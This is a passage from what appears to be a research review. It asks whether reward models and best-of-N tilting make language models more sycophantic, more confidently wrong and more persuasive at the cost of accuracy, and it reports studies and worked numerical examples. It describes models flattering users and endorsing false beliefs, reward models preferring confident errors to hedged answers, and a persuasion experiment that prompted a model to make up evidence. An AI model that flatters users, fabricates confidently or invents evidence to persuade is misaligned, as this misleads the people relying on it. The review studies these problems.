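Because the experimenters fixed the mix at half and half, the study measures reward gaps and does not measure how often a model agrees with false beliefs without instructions. The instructions may also have changed more than the stance. A model told to support the user probably writes more warmly and with fewer reservations, and the study did not control for length or sentiment, as Shapira and colleagues point out. Also, not every prompt contains a falsehood. One of their printed examples asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, where agreement is harmless.

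Their second experiment answers part of the objection. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N with the same reward model on responses from a different base model, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 that was not told to agree or disagree. As $N$ increased, the share of sycophantic selections rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. So gaps measured on artificial responses from one model predicted the direction of change for natural responses from another. A version of the same Llama model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

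### Five newer reward models

The reward models in that study were fairly old and weak. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, most of them close to the state of the art. Three are Skywork models trained with the same procedure from different language models, which were Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters each and a smaller Qwen3 with 0.6 billion. The fourth is the Allen Institute for AI's reward model, which also starts from Llama 3.1. The fifth is an older and much weaker model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the DeBERTa network.

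The test used questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, each with several possible answers. For each reward model, the researchers kept only the questions where it scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a right or wrong suggestion to the user's message and measured how often the reward model favoured the suggested answer. A perfect reward model would favour it 0% of the time when the user is wrong and 100% when the user is right. The second column below gives accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of whether reward models rank good responses above bad ones.

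| Reward model | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Favours the user's answer when it is wrong | Favours the user's answer when it is right | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | 30.8% | 89.3% | 58.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | 23.7% | 95.9% | 72.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 58.3% | 99.6% | 41.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | 43.1% | 84.0% | 40.9 |
| DeBERTa | 26.4% | 63.3% | 60.2% | −3.1 |

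Each reward model had ranked the correct answer first when the user made no suggestion, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the failures on wrong suggestions. Some of these failures may reflect instability more than deference, since any change to a prompt can reverse a close ranking. Skywork-Llama-8B, for example, ranked the correct answer first on all of its questions without a suggestion, but on only 89.3% of them when the user endorsed the correct answer. Instability can hardly account for the whole effect, though, because AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always ranked the correct answer first when the user endorsed it, but favoured a wrong answer more often than not when the user endorsed that instead.

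DeBERTa favoured the user's answer about 60% of the time whether that answer was right or wrong, so its preference gave almost no information about whether the user was correct.

General accuracy is a poor predictor of this bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B scores ten points higher than Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on RewardBench 2, but it favours answers that agree with wrong users 15 percentage points more often. The starting model also matters. The three Skywork models went through the same training, yet the rate at which they favour such answers ranges from 23.7% to 43.1%.

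Shapira and colleagues also tested a DeBERTa reward model, and agreement scored higher on only 30–40% of prompts. The two studies used different measures, so their numbers need not match. The results may differ because Shapira's corrections came with reasons, while Fein and colleagues compared the answer options of quiz questions. The Claude 2 preference model showed a similar contrast between bare denials and explained corrections. If this is right, reward models penalise unexplained disagreement much more than disagreement itself, and a base model that explains its corrections well is less exposed to the bias.

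### Flattery in personal advice

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELEPHANT, a test that uses personal questions, such as those about breakups and quarrels, rather than quiz questions with right answers. It defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's face to excess, where face is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in company. A response can protect face by reassuring the user or endorsing their conduct. It can also avoid challenging them, for instance by accepting a doubtful premise or suggesting breathing exercises to someone who ought to leave a relationship.

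One study compared replies from eight language models with human replies to 3,027 requests for advice. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of their replies, compared with 22% for humans, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60% for humans. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the top-voted comment had found the poster at fault, the models said the poster was not at fault in 42% of cases on average. In one example, the poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

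Cheng and colleagues applied the same measures to preference datasets and concluded that the data reward social sycophancy, though the effect is weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes the finding as a significantly higher rate of social sycophancy in preferred than in rejected responses in four datasets, with small differences. Much of what ELEPHANT counts is also harmless or even kind. For example, reassuring someone who is anxious about an unanswered text message misleads nobody. Human replies are also a questionable standard for warmth, since strangers on the internet can be curt. The Reddit test is closer to sycophancy in the sense used here, because it gives some independent evidence that the user was wrong.

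In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, more flattering, and withdrew it within days after users complained. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term signals of user approval. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and it believed this had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

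This case involves training rather than sampling. The evidence is OpenAI's diagnosis of its own mistake, and no published experiment isolates the cause. The case is still informative about rewards because, by OpenAI's account, one reward signal restrained sycophancy and another encouraged it, so the balance between them mattered. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also came from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest in that situation.

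### How strong is the preference in human data?

Two papers from late 2026 question the usual account that human judges like to be told they are right and that reward models learn this preference from them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta argue that earlier studies often failed to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They therefore used a language model to grade both the user's claim (as valid, invalid, contested and so on) and the response (on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation). The grader matched the majority of three human labelers on 92% of 299 test items.

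They applied it to three collections of human judgments. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judge responses as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users of an open website vote between two models' responses. In Community Alignment, which was designed to capture differences in values, annotators from five countries compare four responses at a time. The gap in the lower rows of the table is how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

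| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
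| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is modest in two datasets and nearly absent in the third. It is often largest where agreement is appropriate, as with valid factual claims. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters clearly favour validation, but Community Alignment annotators slightly favour pushback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the bias is confined to particular combinations of claims, users and instructions, which weakens the idea that people generally prefer flattery.

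That conclusion seems right about people, but a small gap in the data can still matter for tilting. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. If a reward model reproduced that advantage uniformly, tilting at $\beta = 5$ would multiply the odds of the more agreeable response by nearly six, compared with about 1.6 for Community Alignment. These figures are rough because agreeable responses may also differ in quality, especially in Chatbot Arena, where the two responses usually come from different models. On invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable response must have won at least 62% of the comparisons that were not ties.

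A reward model may also overgeneralise from cases where the judges were right. If most users in the data make valid claims, judges will rightly prefer responses that confirm them, and a model trained on those choices may learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility. It would fit the results of Fein and colleagues, whose four newer reward models favour the user's answer 84–99.6% of the time when it is right and show part of that preference when it is wrong. If so, the reward model would still be biased even if every biased judgment were removed from the data.

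Who judges the responses may also matter. Chatbot Arena voters, who wrote the prompts themselves, show by far the largest preference for validation on invalid moral claims, as Shapira's conjecture predicts. But this is weak support at best, because the HH-RLHF crowdworkers show a slightly larger gap than the voters over all claims, and the datasets differ in many other respects.

The Meta team also examined rewards from a prompted language model rather than from human comparisons. They searched for 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy, and wrote grading rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a small Llama model, the emphasised rubrics led to only 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than the suppressed ones. With randomly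 chosen values, the effects went in both directions.

In a comparison of sources of agreement, the largest measured effect came from placing a profile of the user directly before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points on average across 14 models. This effect involved no reward, so for a tilted model, personal context can raise the base rate before any reweighting starts.

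### Is the base model sycophantic already?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through training in three model families (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers have released a checkpoint after each stage. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The stages that matter most here are supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and preference training, in which it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For preference training, the developers used DPO or a related method, which needs no separate reward model, although the ideal solution of DPO is the same tilted distribution.

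The researchers ran three tests on every checkpoint. The first measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, the second measures how often it echoes the user's stated opinion, and the third is ELEPHANT. Each cell below gives the sycophancy score before and after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
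| Echoes the user's opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Flatters in personal advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The mean change over all nine is about 0.3 points. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Later training can add to it without any human preferences. The largest rise in OLMo 3's tendency to echo opinions, 11.7 points, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

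Percentage points understate some of these changes, because a score near 100% has little room to rise. When Tülu 3 goes from 84.8% to 92.0%, its odds of echoing the user double. Even so, the results don't support the usual claim that reward models prefer agreement to the truth, because two of the three models became less likely to abandon a correct answer. Both started near 50%, where a reward gap in either direction would have shown up most clearly.

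Yang and colleagues used the models' internal activations to find out which training data were responsible for the sycophancy. They took 450 questions, each with one answer that agrees with the user and one that does not, and averaged the difference in activations between the two answers. This gave a direction in activation space that seems to represent sycophancy. Pushing the activations along it made free-form answers much more sycophantic in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, but hardly changed those of OLMo 3. The researchers then measured how far each training dataset lay along this direction.

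Examples from supervised fine-tuning and from preference training scored about equally on average. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were fine-tuning datasets. The measure may partly reflect tone, since the top datasets contain many named characters and words like "pleased" and "glad".

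However, Yang and colleagues also found that preferred responses lay further along the sycophancy direction than rejected ones in all three families. The preference data therefore do seem to favour sycophancy a little, even though training on them rarely made much difference. Human preferences may also have influenced the small models indirectly, because frontier models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Their three models are also small, and larger ones may behave differently.

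### What is left of the claim

Yang and colleagues make a good case that preference data are not the main source of sycophancy in the models they studied. The source matters less for tilting than it might seem, because the base model in most tilting experiments has already been through supervised fine-tuning. If that fine-tuning makes models sycophantic, sycophantic responses are common among the candidates. When a model gives in to the user half the time, 16 draws will almost always include both sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses, and the reward model's ranking determines which kind is selected.

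Whether this raises or lowers the overall rate depends on how often the base model already agrees. Suppose that agreement with a false belief scores exactly one point higher than correction on 35% of prompts and exactly one point lower on the other 65%, and that the base model agrees at the same rate on every prompt. The 35% is the middle of the range that Shapira and colleagues found, but the one-point differences are invented.

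| Base model | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom agrees with false beliefs | 5.0% | 5.6% | 10.3% | 26.0% |
| Often agrees with false beliefs | 50.0% | 43.1% | 38.6% | 35.5% |

Both rows approach 35%, the share of prompts on which agreement scores higher. The same reward model therefore makes a frank base model more sycophantic and a sycophantic one less so. This may partly explain why the Claude 2 preference model, which often ranked falsehoods above the truth, still reduced sycophancy in a model instructed to deceive. Real base models probably agree most often on the same difficult prompts where reward models go wrong, which would change the numbers but not the general pattern.

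The average in the second row falls, but on the 35% of prompts where agreement scores higher, tilting at $\beta = 4$ raises the rate of sycophantic answers from 50% to 98%.

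## Do reward models prefer confident fabrication to honest uncertainty?

Sycophancy requires a user who has already stated a belief, but many factual questions come without one. A model that does not know the answer to such a question can admit it or make something up. A confident fabrication is harmful in the sense used here because the reader cannot tell it from a fact. As with sycophancy, the effect of tilting depends on how often the base model produces these answers and how the reward model scores them against answers that admit doubt.

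Made-up answers are probably common. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend an earlier result about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Later training can lower that rate, but not to zero. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. For a question like this, 16 draws may contain no correct answer, which leaves the reward model to score only fabrications and any admissions of ignorance.

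### How reward models rank hedged answers

A hedged answer states its own uncertainty. Fein and colleagues write down the order in which a sound reward model should score hedged and direct answers, provided it is competent at the task. With $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $+U$ for added uncertainty, the order is

$$r(C) \;\ge\; r(C{+}U) \;\ge\; r(I{+}U) \;\ge\; r(I)$$

A correct answer is most useful when stated without hedging. A hedge on a wrong answer at least warns the reader, so a confident wrong answer should rank lowest.

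They tested this on the five reward models from the previous section, again with quiz questions. Each answer had a direct version, "The answer is X", and a hedged version, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". The first two columns of figures below are averages over four question sets, and a sound reward model would be close to 100% in both.

| Reward model | Scores hedged wrong above direct wrong | Scores hedged correct above direct wrong | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) |
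|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |

All five reward models preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged wrong one, which reverses the bottom of the ranking. When both answers were direct, the three 8-billion-parameter models picked the correct one roughly three times out of four. When only the correct answer was hedged, they picked it about half the time. Across all five models, hedging the correct answer reduced how often they picked it by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

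The one exception on a single question set is AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, where the wrong options are chosen to be believable. The lowest rate was 0.7%, for Skywork-Llama-8B on grade-school mathematics questions.

A reward model is right to prefer directness when the answer is correct, but that preference should weaken where its ranking is uncertain. It weakens only slightly. Fein and colleagues separately examined questions where the reward model had ranked a wrong answer above the correct one. Even there, the four newer models preferred the direct version of the correct answer to its hedged version at least 79% of the time on every question set, except for AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA (23.5%).

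In a second test, the team replaced the phrase with a label. They appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to an answer, noted which label scored highest, and correlated that label with whether the reward model had got the question right. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and zero for DeBERTa.

Skywork-Llama-8B therefore has the most informative preference between labels, yet it almost never prefers a hedged wrong answer to a direct one. Both results can hold because a correlation, unlike a tilt, doesn't depend on the overall level of the preference. A reward model could favour "high" on nearly every question and still have a positive correlation if its rare exceptions were on questions it got wrong.

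These tests used one hedging phrase and short quiz answers. They did not include a plain "I don't know" or a more useful hedge that explains what is uncertain and why. Reward models may well score an informative caveat higher than a stock phrase, just as they seem to score explained corrections higher than bare ones. The figures also count how often one answer outscored the other but do not measure by how much, which matters for a tilt but hardly for best-of-N.

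### Higher stated confidence, higher reward

The finding has a precedent in work on numerical confidence scores. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, started from the original RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and appended a random score to each response: 7 to 10 for high confidence, 0 to 3 for low. They then ran four comparisons:

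- the better response against the worse one, with no scores, as a baseline;
- the better response with low confidence against the worse one with high confidence;
- the better response against an identical copy, one with high confidence and one with low;
- the worse response against an identical copy, in the same way.

The two main models tested were ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, and a model trained with DPO, which can serve as a reward model because its probabilities imply a score for each response. Both usually picked the better response in the baseline. When the two texts were identical, both consistently favoured the copy with the higher number, whether the text was the better or the worse response. When the worse response had the high number, both picked it much more often than in the baseline.

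Reward models should prefer high confidence on a good response, so only part of this result counts against them. The faults are that they also prefer high confidence on the bad response, and that a random confidence score can override a difference in quality that the same model detected without it. RewardBench also covers chat and safety, where a worse response isn't necessarily a false one, so the result is more about confidence and general quality than about confidence and truth. Fein and colleagues' quiz questions address the relation between confidence and truth.

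### When tilting removes the hedges

Suppose that a reward model subtracts $h$ points for a hedge and $w$ points for an error. Direct wrong answers then score $-w$. As shown earlier, a group of outputs gains share while its reward is above the current average. If a fraction $a$ of the base model's answers are correct and a fraction $c$ are hedged, the average is $-w(1-a) - hc$, and direct wrong answers gain share under a weak tilt exactly when

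$$w\,a < h\,c$$

In Fein and colleagues' second column, the 8-billion-parameter models scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one in about half of the comparisons. In those cases the penalty for the error, $w$, is smaller than the penalty for the hedge, $h$, so a weak tilt makes confident errors more common whenever the base model hedges at least as often as it is right.

The next table uses invented numbers for a hard question. The base model is right 30% of the time and hedges more when it is wrong. The reward model subtracts one point for a hedge. In the middle columns it also subtracts two points for an error, but in the last two it doesn't penalize errors.

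| Answer | Base model | Errors cost 2, β = 1 | Errors cost 2, β = 2 | Errors cost 0, β = 1 | Errors cost 0, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, direct | 20% | 67% | 91% | 29% | 35% |
| Correct, hedged | 10% | 12% | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| Wrong, hedged | 40% | 7% | 0.5% | 22% | 10% |
| Wrong, direct | 30% | 14% | 2% | 44% | 53% |

When errors are penalized heavily enough, the reward model's bias against hedging does little damage, since most of the answers that lose their hedges are true. With no penalty for errors, confident errors rise from 30% to 53%. Accuracy also rises, from 30% to 38%, even though the reward model cannot tell true answers from false ones. This happens because the base model hedged more often when it was likely to be wrong, so removing hedged answers leaves a larger share of correct ones.

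### Which errors reward models miss

Much therefore depends on how often reward models can detect errors. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 475 factual questions, mostly from real conversations. Each question has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and the reward model succeeds if it scores the accurate one highest. Random scoring would succeed 25% of the time. The errors are often small and deep inside a long answer. One rejected reply about cricket, for instance, mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes.

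Some of the inaccurate answers were natural mistakes by models trying to answer the question, and others came from models instructed to insert subtle errors. When the team built trial versions of the test, reward models did worst on the version with only natural mistakes. The team gives no figure for the difference, and the published test mixes both kinds of error.

Almost all the mistakes in a tilted sampler's candidates are natural ones, because the candidates come from a base model that is trying to answer. These mistakes are plausible under the base model and written in the same style as its true statements. A model told to insert an error has to write something it otherwise wouldn't, which may leave traces that a reward model can detect. Tests with planted errors therefore probably overstate how well a reward model protects against fabrication.

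Even the natural mistakes in the benchmark may be easier to detect than average. Malik and colleagues used GPT-4o to label answers as accurate or not, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet check the labels, and threw out the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Those items probably included the errors that are hardest to detect.

The benchmark also has a safety section, with 450 requests for things like instructions for a homemade tattoo gun. In each item, one response declines at least in part and three comply. All 21 leading models listed in the paper scored lower on factuality than on safety, by 4 to 23.5 percentage points. They averaged 77% on factuality and 92% on safety, so they failed about three times as often on factual errors as on harmful requests.

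| Reward model or judge | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 84.6% | 96.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 79.9% | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted as a judge | 82.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge | 67.4% | 90.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 74.3% | 89.6% |

The two sections differ in more than the type of harm. The opening of a response usually shows whether it declines or complies, but a reward model can detect a false date only if it has the correct one. Some of the complying responses also came from models that the team had deliberately jailbroken. The gap in scores therefore reflects how visible the problem is, and is not evidence that reward models give less weight to truth. But visibility is what matters for tilting, because low scores can suppress only the harm that a reward model detects.

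A reward model can score well on safety and still score poorly on factuality. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same Llama model on two preference datasets. The model trained on Skywork data scored 92.0% on safety and 62.5% on factuality, while the one trained on Tulu data scored 86.7% and 75.4%. A developer who chose between them by safety score would get the model that failed to pick the accurate answer on more than a third of factuality items. A model trained on both datasets kept most of each advantage, scoring 89.6% on safety and 74.3% on factuality.

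### Why grading can reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues propose that a preference for confident answers could come from how benchmarks are scored, even if people have no bias toward confidence. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero, so guessing is the better choice whenever $p$ is above zero.

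They propose a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with the value of $t$ stated in the question. A guess then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6, so it does better to abstain. Ordinary grading is the case $t = 0$. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and they suspect that its rubric may place an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains fabrications.

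The argument applies only partly to tilting. It concerns a test-taker who must decide whether to guess before learning if the guess is right. A model in training is in that position because it has to carry a habit over to new questions, whereas a tilt reweights finished answers after the grader has scored them. Suppose the base model guesses correctly 10% of the time, guesses wrongly 50% of the time and admits ignorance the other 40%. If the grader is always accurate and gives one point only to correct answers, wrong guesses and admissions both score zero, so a tilt keeps their ratio at five to four. At $\beta = 4$, correct guesses make up 86% of outputs, wrong guesses 8% and admissions 6%. If the grader instead gives the point to any definite answer, wrong guesses make up 82% of outputs at the same $\beta$ and admissions 1%.

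Reward models fall somewhere between these two graders. In one respect they are worse than ordinary grading, which gives a confident error and an admission of ignorance the same score. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested score a confident error above the same error with a hedge. Kalai and colleagues' argument mainly helps explain the base model here. If developers have already trained it against tests that never credit "I don't know", it will seldom give a reward model that answer to select.

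### Do the outputs become more confident?

The best evidence on outputs, rather than reward model scores, comes from Leng and colleagues, who compared models before and after preference training. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, the models stated a range of confidence scores before this training, but afterward their scores were almost always near the top of the scale. This held for both a Llama 3 model trained with PPO and a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO.

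In a larger comparison on six datasets, PPO generally raised accuracy but made stated confidence a worse guide to whether the answer was right. The invented example above produces the same two effects when errors aren't penalized, although in real training the accuracy gain probably also has other sources.

They also tested whether the reward model caused the overconfidence. They fine-tuned it to score high confidence above low on better responses, and low above high on worse ones, then repeated the training. On grade-school mathematics, the average mismatch between the Llama model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 6.44 points lower than after ordinary PPO, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher. A control run with the same prompts and the original reward model produced worse calibration than the run with the corrected one. This is fairly good evidence that the bias in the scores caused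 some of the overconfidence. The evidence covers two small model families and confidence stated as a number on request, so it may not carry over to the phrasing of ordinary answers.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect, in which post-training multiplies confident factual errors by 10 to 35. Its numbers are too inconsistent to rely on. For the same untuned Llama 3.1 model and the same 22,267 questions, the number of confident errors works out to 38, 23 or 63, depending on the table. Accuracy falls after instruction tuning in one table and rises in another. The study also defines confidence as the probability a model assigns to its own words, which readers never see, and it does not test a reward model.

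Confident guessing is common in current models. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. But at maximum effort, it guessed instead of declining on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In late October, the firm had measured this rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. This wide range suggests that developers have a lot of control over the behaviour. Rates for finished products do not establish its cause, because fine-tuning examples, grading that gives no credit for abstention and biased reward models could each produce it.

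There is even less evidence for best-of-N, the method closest to an exact tilt in these experiments. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from a small Tulu model. Reward models with higher benchmark scores picked better responses, with an average correlation of 0.87 over seven tasks, and the factuality section was the best predictor. So selecting with a reward model that detects errors does raise accuracy, but none of the seven tasks measures whether the remaining wrong answers were hedged. Fein and colleagues also ran best-of-N, with 64 candidates per prompt, but only to study length.

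Neither experiment therefore shows whether selection replaces hedged errors with confident ones. The scores suggest that it would, especially on questions where the base model often hedges and the reward model cannot detect the error. The effect will be small if the base model rarely hedges.

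## Does selecting for persuasiveness select falsehoods?

In the cases so far, falsehoods scored well because a reward model meant to measure general quality failed to detect them. A political campaign or an advertiser might prefer a reward that measures how much a response changes the reader's mind. Even if the reward model measured this perfectly, falsehoods could become more common if the most persuasive responses tended to be less true.

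Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in three experiments on British adults (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, *Science*, 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a language model, and then rated it again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the position without revealing this goal. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' final opinions and those of a control group, which chatted with a model about topics such as cats or office work. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 positions, and drew 76,977 responses from 42,357 people.

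### Best-of-N at every turn

The team trained the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. Given an unfinished conversation, it predicted how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies to each message, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

This is best-of-N with a score that looks ahead, and its effect accumulates over a conversation. By the bound given earlier, choosing among 12 replies produces a KL divergence from the base model of at most 1.6. Over seven replies the bound adds up to 11, the same as for a single choice among roughly 160,000 whole conversations. Much of that divergence may come from changes in wording that make no difference to a reader.

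The open models were two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, which the team had fine-tuned for ordinary conversation. The commercial models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The team measured accuracy by having GPT-4o extract every checkable claim and a version with web search rate each claim from 0 to 100. A claim counted as accurate if its rating was above 50. On a sample of 198 messages, the ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average rating of two professional fact-checkers.

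The table gives the change that selection caused.

| Change due to selection | Open models, best of 12 | Commercial models, best of 12 | Commercial models, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect (points) | +2.32 | −0.08 | +0.80 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | +1.15 | +0.11 | +0.32 |
| Share of claims rated accurate (points) | −2.22 | −1.20 | −0.30 |
| Participants' rating of how much they learned (points) | +3.28 | +0.24 | +0.80 |

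For the open models, all four changes were statistically significant. The persuasive effect rose by almost a third from a baseline of 7.3 points. With selection, the small Llama model shifted opinions by 9.0 points instead of 5.9, slightly more than an August 2024 version of GPT-4o did without selection. Accuracy fell modestly, by about two claims in every hundred, yet participants felt they had learned more from the less accurate conversations.

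### Why the commercial models changed less

Selection had much less effect on the commercial models. Averaged over both experiments, it added 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8, and the fall in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial training makes a model's replies more consistent, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

The arithmetic of best-of-N supports this. If the candidates' scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of 12 scores $1.63\sigma$ above the mean on average, and the best of 20 scores $1.87\sigma$ above it. Going from 12 candidates to 20 adds only about 15% to the gain, while halving $\sigma$ cuts the gain in half. Side effects depend on variation in the same way. If all the candidates contain about the same number of false claims, choosing among them can't change that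 number much, however widely their reward scores differ.

As with single behaviours, a uniform base model is hard to make worse by selection, and also hard to improve.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the spread independently. The commercial models were also more persuasive to begin with, so they may have been closer to the limit of how persuasive a short conversation can be. Or the reward model may have been worse at ranking polished replies.

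The study's design also partly explains the small effect. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies, such as storytelling, appeals to the participant's moral values, or presenting facts and evidence. Every candidate reply followed the conversation's assigned strategy, so the reward model could not choose between strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that letting it do so would have made the replies more persuasive.

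Having the reward model choose from a mixed pool would probably also have reduced accuracy more. The facts-and-evidence strategy was the most persuasive, with an effect of 10.6 points against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used it, only 62% of claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. The reward model would presumably have favoured these less accurate replies, so the 0.30-point fall in the table may greatly understate how much selection could reduce a commercial model's accuracy.

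### Do the falsehoods do the persuading?

These results allow two explanations. The falsehoods themselves could persuade people, if an invented statistic is more convincing than a real one. Or they could be a by-product, if people respond to the number of claims and a model that makes many claims gets more of them wrong. Removing the falsehoods would make the model much less persuasive in the first case but only slightly less in the second.

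Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. To test whether falsehood also adds to persuasion, the team gave the larger Llama model a prompt that told it to make up evidence whenever a fabrication would persuade better than the truth. Compared with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt, accuracy fell by 2.5 points and persuasion did not rise (the estimated change was −0.73 points, with a 95% interval from −1.74 to 0.28).

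This test is weaker than it sounds because the prompt barely changed the model's behaviour. Conversations under the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt in that experiment averaged about nine claims. If conversations under this prompt did too, a fall of 2.5 points means one extra false claim in every four or five conversations. The result is evidence against a large benefit from permission to lie, but it doesn't show how persuasive a model that lied freely would be.

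The second piece of evidence is a regression across all the experimental conditions that predicts the average change of opinion from the total number of claims and the number of false ones. The coefficient on false claims was negative in all four sets of conversations and statistically significant in two. The coefficient on total claims gives the predicted effect of one more true claim, and the sum of the two coefficients gives the predicted effect of one more false claim, both in points of opinion change.

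| Set of conversations | One more accurate claim | One more false claim |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first conversation | +1.21 | −2.24 |
| First experiment, second conversation | +0.43 | +0.23 |
| Second experiment | +0.49 | +0.14 |
| Third experiment | +0.31 | +0.01 |

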